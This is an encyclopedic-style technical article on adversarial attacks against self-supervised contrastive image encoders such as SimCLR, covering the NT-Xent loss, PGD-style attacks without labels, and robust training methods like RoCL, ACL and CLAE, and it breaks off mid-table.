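# Adversarial attacks on self-supervised contrastive visual representations

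## Contrastive learning and adversarial examples up to early 2020

An adversarial attack on a self-supervised visual representation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that causes an encoder to represent the image wrongly. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or representation. Self-supervised training takes its signal from the images themselves, without human labels. Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that trains the encoder to produce similar representations for altered copies of one image and dissimilar representations for different images. An attacker who can compute this training objective can reverse it to find a change, usually too faint for a person to notice, that moves an image's representation away from those of its altered copies and toward those of other images.

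A developer trains an encoder of this kind once, at great cost, and others build classifiers, search engines and object detectors on top of it. A weakness in the encoder can therefore affect all of these systems.

The first adversarial attacks on self-supervised contrastive representations date from 2020. They combined two previously separate lines of research, on training encoders without labels and on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.

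### One image through SimCLR

In February 2020, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced SimCLR, the contrastive method behind much of the later attack literature, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. From each photograph in a batch of, say, 4,096 unlabelled ones, SimCLR makes two random versions, called views. For each view, it crops a random patch, resizes it to the original dimensions, sometimes flips it, distorts the colours and applies a blur. If the photograph shows a dog, one view might contain the dog's head with a green tint, and the other its back and some grass in grey.

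Each view then passes through the encoder, by default a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network that produces a representation of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, turns these into a vector of 128 numbers. SimCLR scales this vector to length one, so that only its direction matters, and measures the similarity of two views as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

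The batch now consists of 8,192 vectors, two per photograph. Choose one view of the dog as the anchor, the view to compare with the rest. The other view of the dog is its positive. The 8,190 views of the other photographs are its negatives. SimCLR's loss, which Chen and colleagues named NT-Xent (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy), is for this one anchor

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k} \exp(s_{k}/\tau)}$$

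where $s_+$ is the similarity between anchor and positive, $s_k$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative number $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. In words: divide each similarity by the temperature and exponentiate it, work out what share of the total belongs to the positive, and take minus the logarithm of that share. The loss is zero if the positive has the whole share and grows as the negatives take more of it. Every view in the batch serves once as the anchor, and training lowers the average.

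A low temperature lets the few nearest negatives dominate the loss, and with it the gradient that an attack follows. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and all 8,190 negatives have similarity 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive contributes exp(9), or about 8,100, and each negative contributes 1, so the positive's share is about half. If one negative, perhaps another dog, rises to 0.9 as well, it also contributes about 8,100, roughly as much as the other 8,189 negatives together. At a temperature of 1, the same negative would contribute only about 2.5 against 1 for each of the others, a negligible part of the total.

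Chen and colleagues measured this concentration with 4,096 candidates. At a temperature of 1 the entropy of the shares was 8.3, which is what an even spread over 4,096 candidates gives; at 0.05 it was 1.0, as if fewer than three candidates held all the weight. Neither extreme trained the best encoder. A linear classifier on the resulting representations recognised 58.0% of ImageNet test images at temperature 1, 59.7% at 0.05 and 64.4% at 0.1. (ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.)

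After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder, because the head's output has lost information that later tasks may need. In one test, Chen and colleagues added rotations to the augmentations and then trained a small network to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. The network was right 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's representation and 25.6% when given the head's output, compared with 25% for guessing. The encoder's representation was also better for recognising objects, by more than ten percentage points. The loss is computed on the head's output, but later tasks use the encoder's representation, so an attack that raises the loss targets that representation only indirectly.

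### Every image as its own class

The NT-Xent formula is the ordinary loss of a classifier, with image views in place of labels. A classifier for animals computes a score for "dog", "cat" and so on, then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponentiate-and-divide step (the softmax). Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. In SimCLR, the candidate answers are the other views in the batch, and the correct answer is the one that came from the same photograph.

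*Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) treats each of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images as its own class. The method was motivated by the behaviour of classifiers trained on labelled images. Given a picture of a leopard, such a classifier also assigns a high score to "jaguar" and a low one to "bookcase", even though the labels don't indicate which classes look alike. This suggested that a network trained to distinguish individual images might also learn which images are similar.

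An ordinary classifier learns a weight vector for each class, which makes little sense when each class is a single image. Wu and colleagues replaced each image's class weights with a stored representation of the image, kept in a table called a memory bank. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 63.0% to 80.8%. SimCLR has no memory bank and instead draws its negatives from the current batch, which is why it benefits from large batches.

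Because the contrastive loss treats each image as its own class, it treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives and pushes them apart. Such a pair is a false negative. In a random batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs, an anchor has about eight false negatives if the 1,000 classes are roughly equal in size. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about one negative in ten is false. Without labels, the loss cannot distinguish false negatives from true ones.

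### Adversarial examples in labelled classification

The second line of research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was typically invisible to the eye. Their well-known examples include ordinary photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich" after the change.

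Szegedy and colleagues also tested a network that had learned its features without labels from about ten million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on top of those features and found small changes to images that made it miss cars, so learning the features without labels did not protect the detector. However, they searched for these changes using the detector, which was trained with labels.

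Later work mostly fixed a maximum size for the change in advance and measured how much damage an attack could do within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon, and it usually applies to each pixel separately. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. One rationale for a per-pixel limit is that 8-bit images discard brightness differences below 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes of about that size.

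They also gave the first cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ its classification loss. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to networks behaving largely linearly and images having very many pixels. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ aligned with the weights shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels even when the change to each pixel stays the same size. With a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified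 89.4% of the attacked images of handwritten MNIST digits.

FGSM is exact only for a linear model. For a deep network it follows the slope at the starting point and never checks whether the slope has changed along the way, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stressed that its design favours speed over finding the best perturbation. The stronger standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps instead:

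$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The endpoints were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD.

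The same work set out the defence that has lasted, adversarial training, as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. The trainer runs PGD against the current network on every batch, then updates the weights on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network that classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same type of network scored 95.2% on unmodified images after ordinary training, about eight points higher. Training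 against FGSM takes less computation but failed at this budget, because the network fitted the narrow set of one-step examples and showed no resistance to PGD.

### Testing an encoder

An encoder does not output a class, so its classification accuracy cannot be measured directly. Researchers usually evaluate its representations with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its representations using labelled images, and measure the accuracy of the two together on new images. On ImageNet, SimCLR reached 69.3% by this test with a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a version four times as wide, which matched a standard ResNet-50 trained entirely with labels.

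With the probe attached, the encoder is part of an ordinary classifier, so all the attacks above apply. The tester reports clean accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and robust accuracy, measured on attacked ones. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe training the linear layer either on clean images alone or on attacked ones as well. Robust accuracy measures somewhat different things under the two procedures.

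Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A weak attack leaves more images correctly classified, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the classification loss. When a network is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of the loss shrinks toward zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model, dividing all class scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

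Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, but from 64.25% to zero for one defence on MNIST.

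AutoAttack soon became the common test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models. These robust accuracies are upper estimates, since a better attack can only lower them. A robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is less reliable than one measured with AutoAttack.

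### The missing label

FGSM, PGD and adversarial training are all defined in terms of the correct label $y$. At test time, the linear probe provides the classes and the labelled test set provides $y$. Contrastive pre-training has neither, because it uses only unlabelled images and the network outputs directions on a sphere. An attack therefore has no correct class to move the output away from, and the inner maximisation in adversarial training has no classification loss to maximise. Kim and colleagues identified this as the reason existing attacks did not carry over to unlabelled data. Some earlier researchers had used unlabelled images in adversarial training by having a model guess their labels, but that model still needed labelled images to learn from.

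One older attack, developed by Sabour and colleagues and described in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), needs no class labels. It changes an image, within a per-pixel limit, to bring its internal representation as close as possible to that of a second image, the guide. The attack minimises $\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_g)\|^2$, where $\phi$ is the output of some layer, $x'$ the altered image and $x_g$ the guide. It could in principle run on any encoder, but it is a targeted attack, so someone has to pick the guide, and success means producing a representation similar to that particular image's.

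The method does not supply a general standard of error for an image with neither a label nor a target. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a survey of later work, add that the choice of standard, which was settled for classifiers, is open for encoders. A classifier is trained on the task it is used for, but an encoder is trained on one task and used for others, so a perturbation that causes errors on the training task may not cause errors on the later ones. NT-Xent still offers a candidate standard, because for every anchor it defines the positive as the correct answer and provides thousands of wrong ones.

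## How an attack on the contrastive loss works

In June 2020, Kim and colleagues built an attack from the NT-Xent loss. Contrastive training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights. Their instance-wise attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the pixels of a single view, without using labels. It is meant to make the network match the altered view with a different photograph instead of with the other view of the same one.

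### The algorithm

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a dog and a batch of other photographs. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw two random views of the dog. One is the anchor, whose pixels the attack will change. The other is the positive.
2. Run the positive and the views of the other photographs (the negatives) through the encoder and the projection head. Keep the resulting vectors fixed from here on.
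3. Run the anchor through the same two networks and compute its NT-Xent loss, then the gradient of that loss with respect to the anchor's pixels.
4. Change every pixel value by one small, fixed amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
5. Move any value that has left the perturbation budget back to the budget's edge, and return to step 3 with the altered anchor.

In symbols, one round is

$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi\Big(t(x)^{i} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{t(x)^{i}}\, \ell(t(x)^{i}, t'(x), \{\text{negatives}\})\big)\Big)$$

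where $t(x)^i$ is the anchor after $i$ rounds, $t'(x)$ is the positive and $\ell$ is NT-Xent. This is PGD with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss, and the second view in place of the correct label.

Kim and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 (0.0314 when pixel values run from 0 to 1) and seven steps of 0.007. A pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the edge of the budget on the fifth step, and the projection keeps it there. The seven steps add up to about one and a half times the budget, which leaves some room to reverse a pixel's change if the gradient changes direction.

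*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) showed that this attack and the labelled one are special cases of a single procedure. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget, takes signed gradient steps on any differentiable loss, and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Petrov and Kwiatkowska perturb the photograph itself and use an augmented copy as the positive. Kim and colleagues instead perturb an augmented view, which suits training because the network receives only views then. An attacker who wants to submit an altered photograph to a working system would use Petrov and Kwiatkowska's version.

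### The gradient

The formula for the gradient shows where these steps take the anchor. Write $u$ for the anchor's vector after scaling to length one, $v_+$ for the positive's and $v_k$ for that of negative number $k$. The similarities are then the products $u \cdot v_+$ and $u \cdot v_k$, and NT-Xent becomes

$$\ell = -\frac{u \cdot v_+}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{u \cdot v_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{u \cdot v_k/\tau}\Big)$$

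Let $p_+$ and $p_k$ be the softmax shares of the positive and of each negative. Differentiating the first term with respect to $u$ gives $-v_+/\tau$. Differentiating the logarithm gives the average of all the candidate vectors, weighted by their shares and divided by $\tau$. The total is

$$\nabla_u \ell = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(-(1-p_+)\,v_+ + \sum_k p_k v_k\Big) = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k p_k\,(v_k - v_+)$$

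The last step holds because $1 - p_+$ equals the sum of the $p_k$. Chen and colleagues list the same expression with the opposite sign because they give the direction in which training moves $u$.

Each difference $v_k - v_+$ points from the positive to one negative, so raising the loss moves the anchor away from the positive and toward the negatives, most strongly toward the nearest, which has the largest $p_k$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the matching result for the similarities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the anchor's similarity to negative $k$ is $p_k/\tau$, and the derivative with respect to its similarity to the positive is minus the sum of these terms over all negatives. The push away from the positive is therefore as strong as all the pulls toward negatives combined.

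The gradient can also be split into a length and a direction. Let $r_k$ be the weight of negative $k$ among the negatives alone, so that the $r_k$ add up to one, and let $\bar v = \sum_k r_k v_k$ be the average negative under these weights. Then

$$\nabla_u \ell = \frac{1-p_+}{\tau}\,(\bar v - v_+)$$

The fraction in front affects only how long the gradient is. Its direction depends on the $r_k$ alone.

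Two corrections connect this formula to the pixels. The projection head outputs a vector $z$ of arbitrary length, and the loss uses $u = z/\|z\|$. Any part of the gradient that points along $u$ would only make $z$ longer or shorter, which the scaling cancels. Writing $g$ for $\nabla_u \ell$, the gradient for $z$ is

$$\nabla_z \ell = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\big(g - (g \cdot u)\,u\big)$$

so the attack moves $u$ along the surface of the sphere. The second correction is the chain rule through the two networks, $\nabla_x \ell = J^{\top} \nabla_z \ell$, where $J$ holds the derivative of every entry of $z$ with respect to every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, $J$ has 128 rows and 3,072 columns. Backpropagation computes the product without ever writing the matrix out. $J$ also limits the attack, because $u$ can move only in directions that small pixel changes produce.

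The scaling correction matters when the anchor and the positive start out identical. The push away from the positive then points entirely along $u$, so the correction removes it and only the negatives provide a direction. Kim and colleagues tried using the unaltered anchor as its own positive. This worked nearly as well as using a second view, and the robust accuracy of encoders trained on the two versions differed by less than two percentage points. An attack that only increases the distance from the clean representation has no negatives, so its gradient at the start is zero. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore begin such attacks with a small random change.

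### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The temperature is 0.5, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, and there are three negatives instead of the hundreds in a real batch.

| | Similarity before | Share before | Similarity after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 61% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Negative A | 0.3 | 18% | 0.8 | 58% |
| Negative B | −0.1 | 8% | −0.1 | 10% |
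| Negative C | 0.1 | 12% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Loss | 0.49 | | 1.74 | |

Before the attack, dividing the four similarities by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 6.05, 1.82, 0.82 and 1.22. The positive's share of the total is 6.05/9.91, or 0.61, so the loss is minus the logarithm of 0.61, which is 0.49. After the attack, the positive's term falls to 1.49 and negative A's rises to 4.95, which raises the loss to 1.74. If the network could not tell the four candidates apart, each would have a quarter of the total and the loss would be 1.39. The attacked network does worse than guessing because it matches the dog with photograph A.

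The formula also gives the direction of the first step. Suppose the four candidate vectors are at right angles to one another. If $u$ moved by a small multiple $h$ of the uncorrected gradient, its similarity to the positive would fall by $0.78h$ and its similarity to A would rise by $0.37h$. With the correction for scaling, the fall would be only $0.25h$ and the rise would be $0.54h$. The anchor $u$ starts so close to the positive that most of the push away from the positive points along $u$ and has no effect. In this example, the attack gains more at first by approaching A than by leaving the positive.

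The weights change as the anchor moves. Negative A has 47% of the negatives' combined weight before the attack and 71% after it, so the attack increasingly pushes the anchor toward that one photograph. Qi and Shah also give an FGSM form of the attack, which uses only the initial weights and so can't adjust to this change.

### What the temperature does

The temperature appears twice in the gradient, once as the factor $1/\tau$ and once inside the weights. The weights determine where the attack goes. For the similarities before the attack, they are:

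| Temperature | Weight of A (0.3) | Weight of C (0.1) | Weight of B (−0.1) | Length factor $(1-p_+)/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 32% | 21% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the average negative $\bar v$ is almost the same as A, so the attack pulls the dog toward that one photograph. This resembles a targeted attack, except that the attacker doesn't choose the target. The batch and the encoder determine which photograph is nearest, and the target can change if another negative becomes nearer during the attack.

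Wang and Liu worked out the extremes. As the temperature approaches infinity, all negatives receive equal weight, and $\bar v$ becomes their plain average. If the negatives point in many different directions, they largely cancel out in that average, and what remains is mostly a push away from the positive. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max} - s_+,\, 0)$$

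where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the nearest negative. In this limit, only the nearest negative counts, and the loss is flat at zero as long as the positive is nearer. An attacker who starts from a correctly matched image then has no slope to follow.

Chen and colleagues measured entropies of 8.2 at a temperature of 0.5 and 4.5 at 0.1, which suggest how concentrated an attack on a real encoder is at these commonly used temperatures. An even split among about 3,600 candidates would give the first entropy, and an even split among about 90 would give the second. Many photographs therefore share the pull at 0.5, the setting Kim and colleagues chose, while a much smaller group, though still far more than one, shares it at 0.1. The three-negative example exaggerates how much a single neighbour dominates at 0.1, because a large batch usually contains several near neighbours.

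The nearest negatives are also the most likely to be false negatives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that a low temperature penalises the most similar images heavily, which makes training less tolerant of false negatives. The same weights determine how much each negative influences the attack. Suppose the example had a fourth negative, a photograph of another dog with similarity 0.7. It would have 51% of the negatives' weight at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At the lower temperature, nearly all of the attack would go toward making one dog look like another. The loss would rise steeply, but a classifier built on the encoder might still label the image "dog".

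The loss is therefore a poor measure of damage when temperatures differ. In the worked example, the similarities after the attack give a loss of 1.74 at a temperature of 0.5 and 6.0 at 0.1, although the vectors are the same.

### Why the steps use only the sign

A well-trained encoder usually matches a clean view with its positive, so $p_+$ is close to one and the gradient is small. In the example, the length factor is 27 times smaller at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.5. If the attack changed each pixel in proportion to the gradient, its first steps at the lower temperature would hardly alter the image, which might still be close to the starting point after seven steps.

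Taking the sign of each derivative removes this problem, because each pixel value moves by the full step size $\alpha$, however small its derivative. The factor $(1-p_+)/\tau$ scales the derivatives of all pixels equally, so it cannot change their signs. The temperature then affects the attack only through the weights $r_k$.

The signed step is also the best available step under a per-pixel limit of $\alpha$, as long as the loss is roughly linear over that distance. The loss increases most when every pixel moves by exactly $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the increase is then $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Many tiny derivatives can therefore add up to a large increase, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success of FGSM on classifiers.

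Taking the sign of the gradient does not help when the gradient is exactly zero, which happens when the anchor's only reference is the anchor itself. Rounding can also make the gradient zero, as Croce and Hein found for overconfident classifiers. The same can happen with NT-Xent at a very low temperature, because the negatives' shares can become too small to register beside the positive's. An attack that fails for this reason is not evidence about the encoder's robustness. A simple check is to raise the temperature used in the attack, which does not have to match the one used in training.

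### What the attacker must have

The attack needs gradients, so the attacker must have the network's weights or another way to get them. This is called white-box access, and anyone who downloads a published encoder has it.

The projection head is harder to obtain because SimCLR discards it after training. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One knows the encoder and the linear classifier, and raises the classification loss without using the head. The other knows everything about pre-training, including the head, the loss and the training images, and raises the pre-training loss.

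The attack on the pre-training loss harms classification, even though the classifier never uses the head. Ghofrani and colleagues ran it for 40 steps on a contrastive ResNet-50 encoder with no adversarial training. It reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.27% to 19.58% with a budget of 4/255, and to 7.19% with 16/255. Random guessing would give 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 60.28% to 5.52% with the 4/255 budget.

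An attack that uses labels appears to be even more effective. When Kim and colleagues ran labelled PGD on their own SimCLR encoder, also a ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 0.07% with a budget of 8/255. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their encoders differently, but the labelled attack should be stronger because its gradient pushes an image toward the nearest wrong class, while the contrastive gradient pushes it toward the nearest other photographs, some of which show the right class.

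Kim and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations transfer to other networks. They attacked one of their adversarially trained encoders through its projection head, then gave the altered images to a classifier adversarially trained with labels. The classifier got 81.63% of clean images right, but only 47.25% of the images perturbed with a budget of 8/255. Labelled PGD on the same encoder with a linear layer was less effective, and the classifier got 69.83% of those images right.

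Doubling the budget to 16/255 in this test left the accuracy under the contrastive attack almost unchanged, at 47.42%, although a larger perturbation should do more harm. The attack may have started from augmented views. If the test images were already cropped and recoloured, the augmentation alone would account for some of the errors at either budget. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the attack than the figures from Ghofrani and colleagues.

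An attacker without the original head can compute the loss directly on the encoder's representation, as Petrov and Kwiatkowska do when they write out the attack by Kim and colleagues. The attacker can also train a new head on unlabelled images while keeping the encoder frozen. Both options change $J$ and the similarities, and therefore the perturbation. Attacks that only move a representation away from its clean version don't need a head or negatives.

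The attacker must also supply the negatives. These need not come from the original training set, but they determine $\bar v$ and therefore the direction of the attack. The representation of a dog photograph moves in a different direction depending on whether the batch contains wolves, other dogs or furniture. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write out the version with one negative, where the gradient reduces to a multiple of $v_1 - v_+$. The temperature then no longer affects the direction, and the attack pulls the representation toward whichever image the attacker happened to sample as the negative.

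All these versions hold the negatives fixed while the anchor changes. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, perturb the whole batch together instead. They treat each altered image as one of the candidates with which the network compares the clean views. The altered copy of image $k$ is the positive for its own clean view and a negative for all the others, so its perturbation enters the loss of every image in the batch. With $u_i$ for the clean view of image $i$ and $p_{ik}$ for the share of candidate $k$ in that view's loss, the gradient for candidate $k$ is

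$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{i \neq k} p_{ik}\, u_i - (1 - p_{kk})\, u_k\Big)$$

The altered image moves away from its own clean view and toward the views that already resemble it, which makes it a harder negative for them. Qi and Shah's training method, AdCo, applies the sum in this formula directly to a stored set of negative vectors, without changing any pixels. In Ho and Vasconcelos's attack, the perturbation of a photograph depends on how similar that photograph is to every other one in the batch and on how similar the others are to one another, so the same view of a dog can receive a different perturbation in each batch.

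## The three attacks of 2020 and what training on them achieved

In 2020, three teams built attacks from the contrastive loss so they could train encoders on the attacked images. Kim and colleagues call their training method Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL). Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, call theirs ACL. The whole-batch attack by Ho and Vasconcelos is part of a method called Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples (CLAE). RoCL and ACL are meant to produce encoders that resist attacks. Ho and Vasconcelos used attacked images as harder training material to get better representations of ordinary images, and they write that robustness is not their goal.

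| | RoCL | ACL | CLAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | One view of each photograph | Both views of each photograph, jointly | A copy of one view of every photograph in the batch, jointly |
| Attack steps during training | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Use of the attacked images | Extra positives | A pair to match with each other or with a clean view | Positives for their own clean views, negatives for all others |
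| Aim | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, mainly after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |

### What each method trains on

RoCL makes two views of a photograph and attacks one of them. It then trains the network to match the unattacked anchor with two positives, the other clean view and the attacked copy:

$$\ell_{\text{RoCL}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{adv}}/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{adv}}/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

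Here $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the anchor's similarity to the attacked copy. The formula has a weakness: because both positives are inside one logarithm, each pulls on the anchor in proportion to its own exponential. If the clean positive has similarity 0.9 and the attacked copy 0.2, then at a temperature of 0.5 the attacked copy supplies only about 20% of the pull, even though it is the one that needs correcting.

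RoCL also has a second term, which treats the attacked copy as the anchor and the other clean view as its positive. Kim and colleagues give this term a weight of only 1/256, but the weight affects the result. In shorter training runs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 35.12% to 38.05% across weights between 1/512 and 1/16. One reviewer of the paper complained that the main text didn't mention the term.

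ACL comes in three variants. Adversarial-to-Adversarial attacks both views at once, pushing their representations apart, and trains the network to match the two attacked views. Adversarial-to-Standard attacks one view and matches it with a clean one, which gives the network an easier task. Dual Stream, which Jiang and colleagues recommend, gives equal weight to the ordinary SimCLR loss on the clean pair and the Adversarial-to-Adversarial loss on the attacked pair.

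CLAE also trains on the sum of a clean loss and an attacked loss. Each perturbation affects the denominator of the loss for every photograph in the batch, so training on the attacked loss provides harder negatives as well as a harder positive.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Networks such as ResNet contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. Attacked images produce different feature averages from clean ones, so a mixed batch gives statistics that fit neither kind well.

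Jiang and colleagues therefore keep two sets of batch-normalisation parameters, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while both share all the convolutional weights. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Dual Stream reached 82.19% clean and 52.82% robust accuracy with two sets, compared with 73.15% and 40.10% with one. CLAE also uses two sets, following earlier work on training with labels. However, Ho and Vasconcelos found that the statistics of clean and attacked images differed less than other researchers had reported for attacks that use labels.

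A finished classifier has no way to detect which images have been attacked, so it has to use one set of batch-normalization parameters for all of them. Jiang and colleagues use the set for attacked images by default, but they also tested both sets on a frozen Dual Stream encoder with a linear probe. With the set for clean images, the probe scored 91.02% on clean images and 0.20% on attacked ones. With the set for attacked images and the same convolutional weights, it scored 79.76% and 30.31%. Training the linear layer on attacked images raised the latter set's robust accuracy to 44.22% and lowered its clean accuracy to 74.22%, but robust accuracy with the clean set was still only 0.28%. With the clean set, the encoder is therefore about as accurate and as fragile as SimCLR's, and making it robust means losing at least eleven points of clean accuracy.

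### How robust the frozen encoders were

Kim and colleagues compared RoCL with labelled methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. All the robust methods used a budget of 8/255 during training. TRADES, one of the labelled methods, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

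| | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, linear probe | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| RoCL, linear probe | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| RoCL, linear layer trained on attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% |

Training on attacked views raised the frozen encoder's robust accuracy by about 40 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 7.5. The encoder was trained without labels, but with an ordinary linear probe its robust accuracy came within about four points of supervised adversarial training. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where RoCL reached 19.31% and supervised adversarial training reached 20.09%. With the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 43.56% and 46.76%.

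RoCL outperforms supervised adversarial training on ResNet-18 only when its linear layer is trained on attacked images. That layer learns from labels, and PGD uses the same labels to attack it during training. One reviewer therefore objected to the claim that RoCL trains robust networks "without any labels", since only the encoder is trained without them. Another questioned the use of a linear layer to test robustness and preferred fine-tuning. But the linear test has the advantage of leaving the pre-trained encoder unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on features altered by labelled training.

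RoCL's frozen encoder also scored higher than ACL's with either kind of linear layer, on both clean and attacked images. The comparison is rough because each team used its own training and attack settings. Still, it suggests that not every method needs separate batch-normalisation statistics, since Kim and colleagues describe only one shared set.

Kim and colleagues also tested attacks under other limits. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and an $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Under the larger $\ell_1$ budget, RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy, compared with 55.74% for supervised adversarial training. Under $\ell_2$, RoCL was behind at a budget of 0.25 (66.39% against 72.26%) but ahead at 0.5 (63.82% against 59.26%). Doubling the $\ell_2$ budget therefore lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than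 three. Either RoCL resists such attacks unusually well or PGD was ineffective at exploiting the larger budget against it, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What pre-training adds to fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues meant ACL mainly as a starting point for labelled adversarial training. They pre-trained a ResNet-18, added a linear layer, and then updated all the weights with TRADES. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

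| Pre-training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
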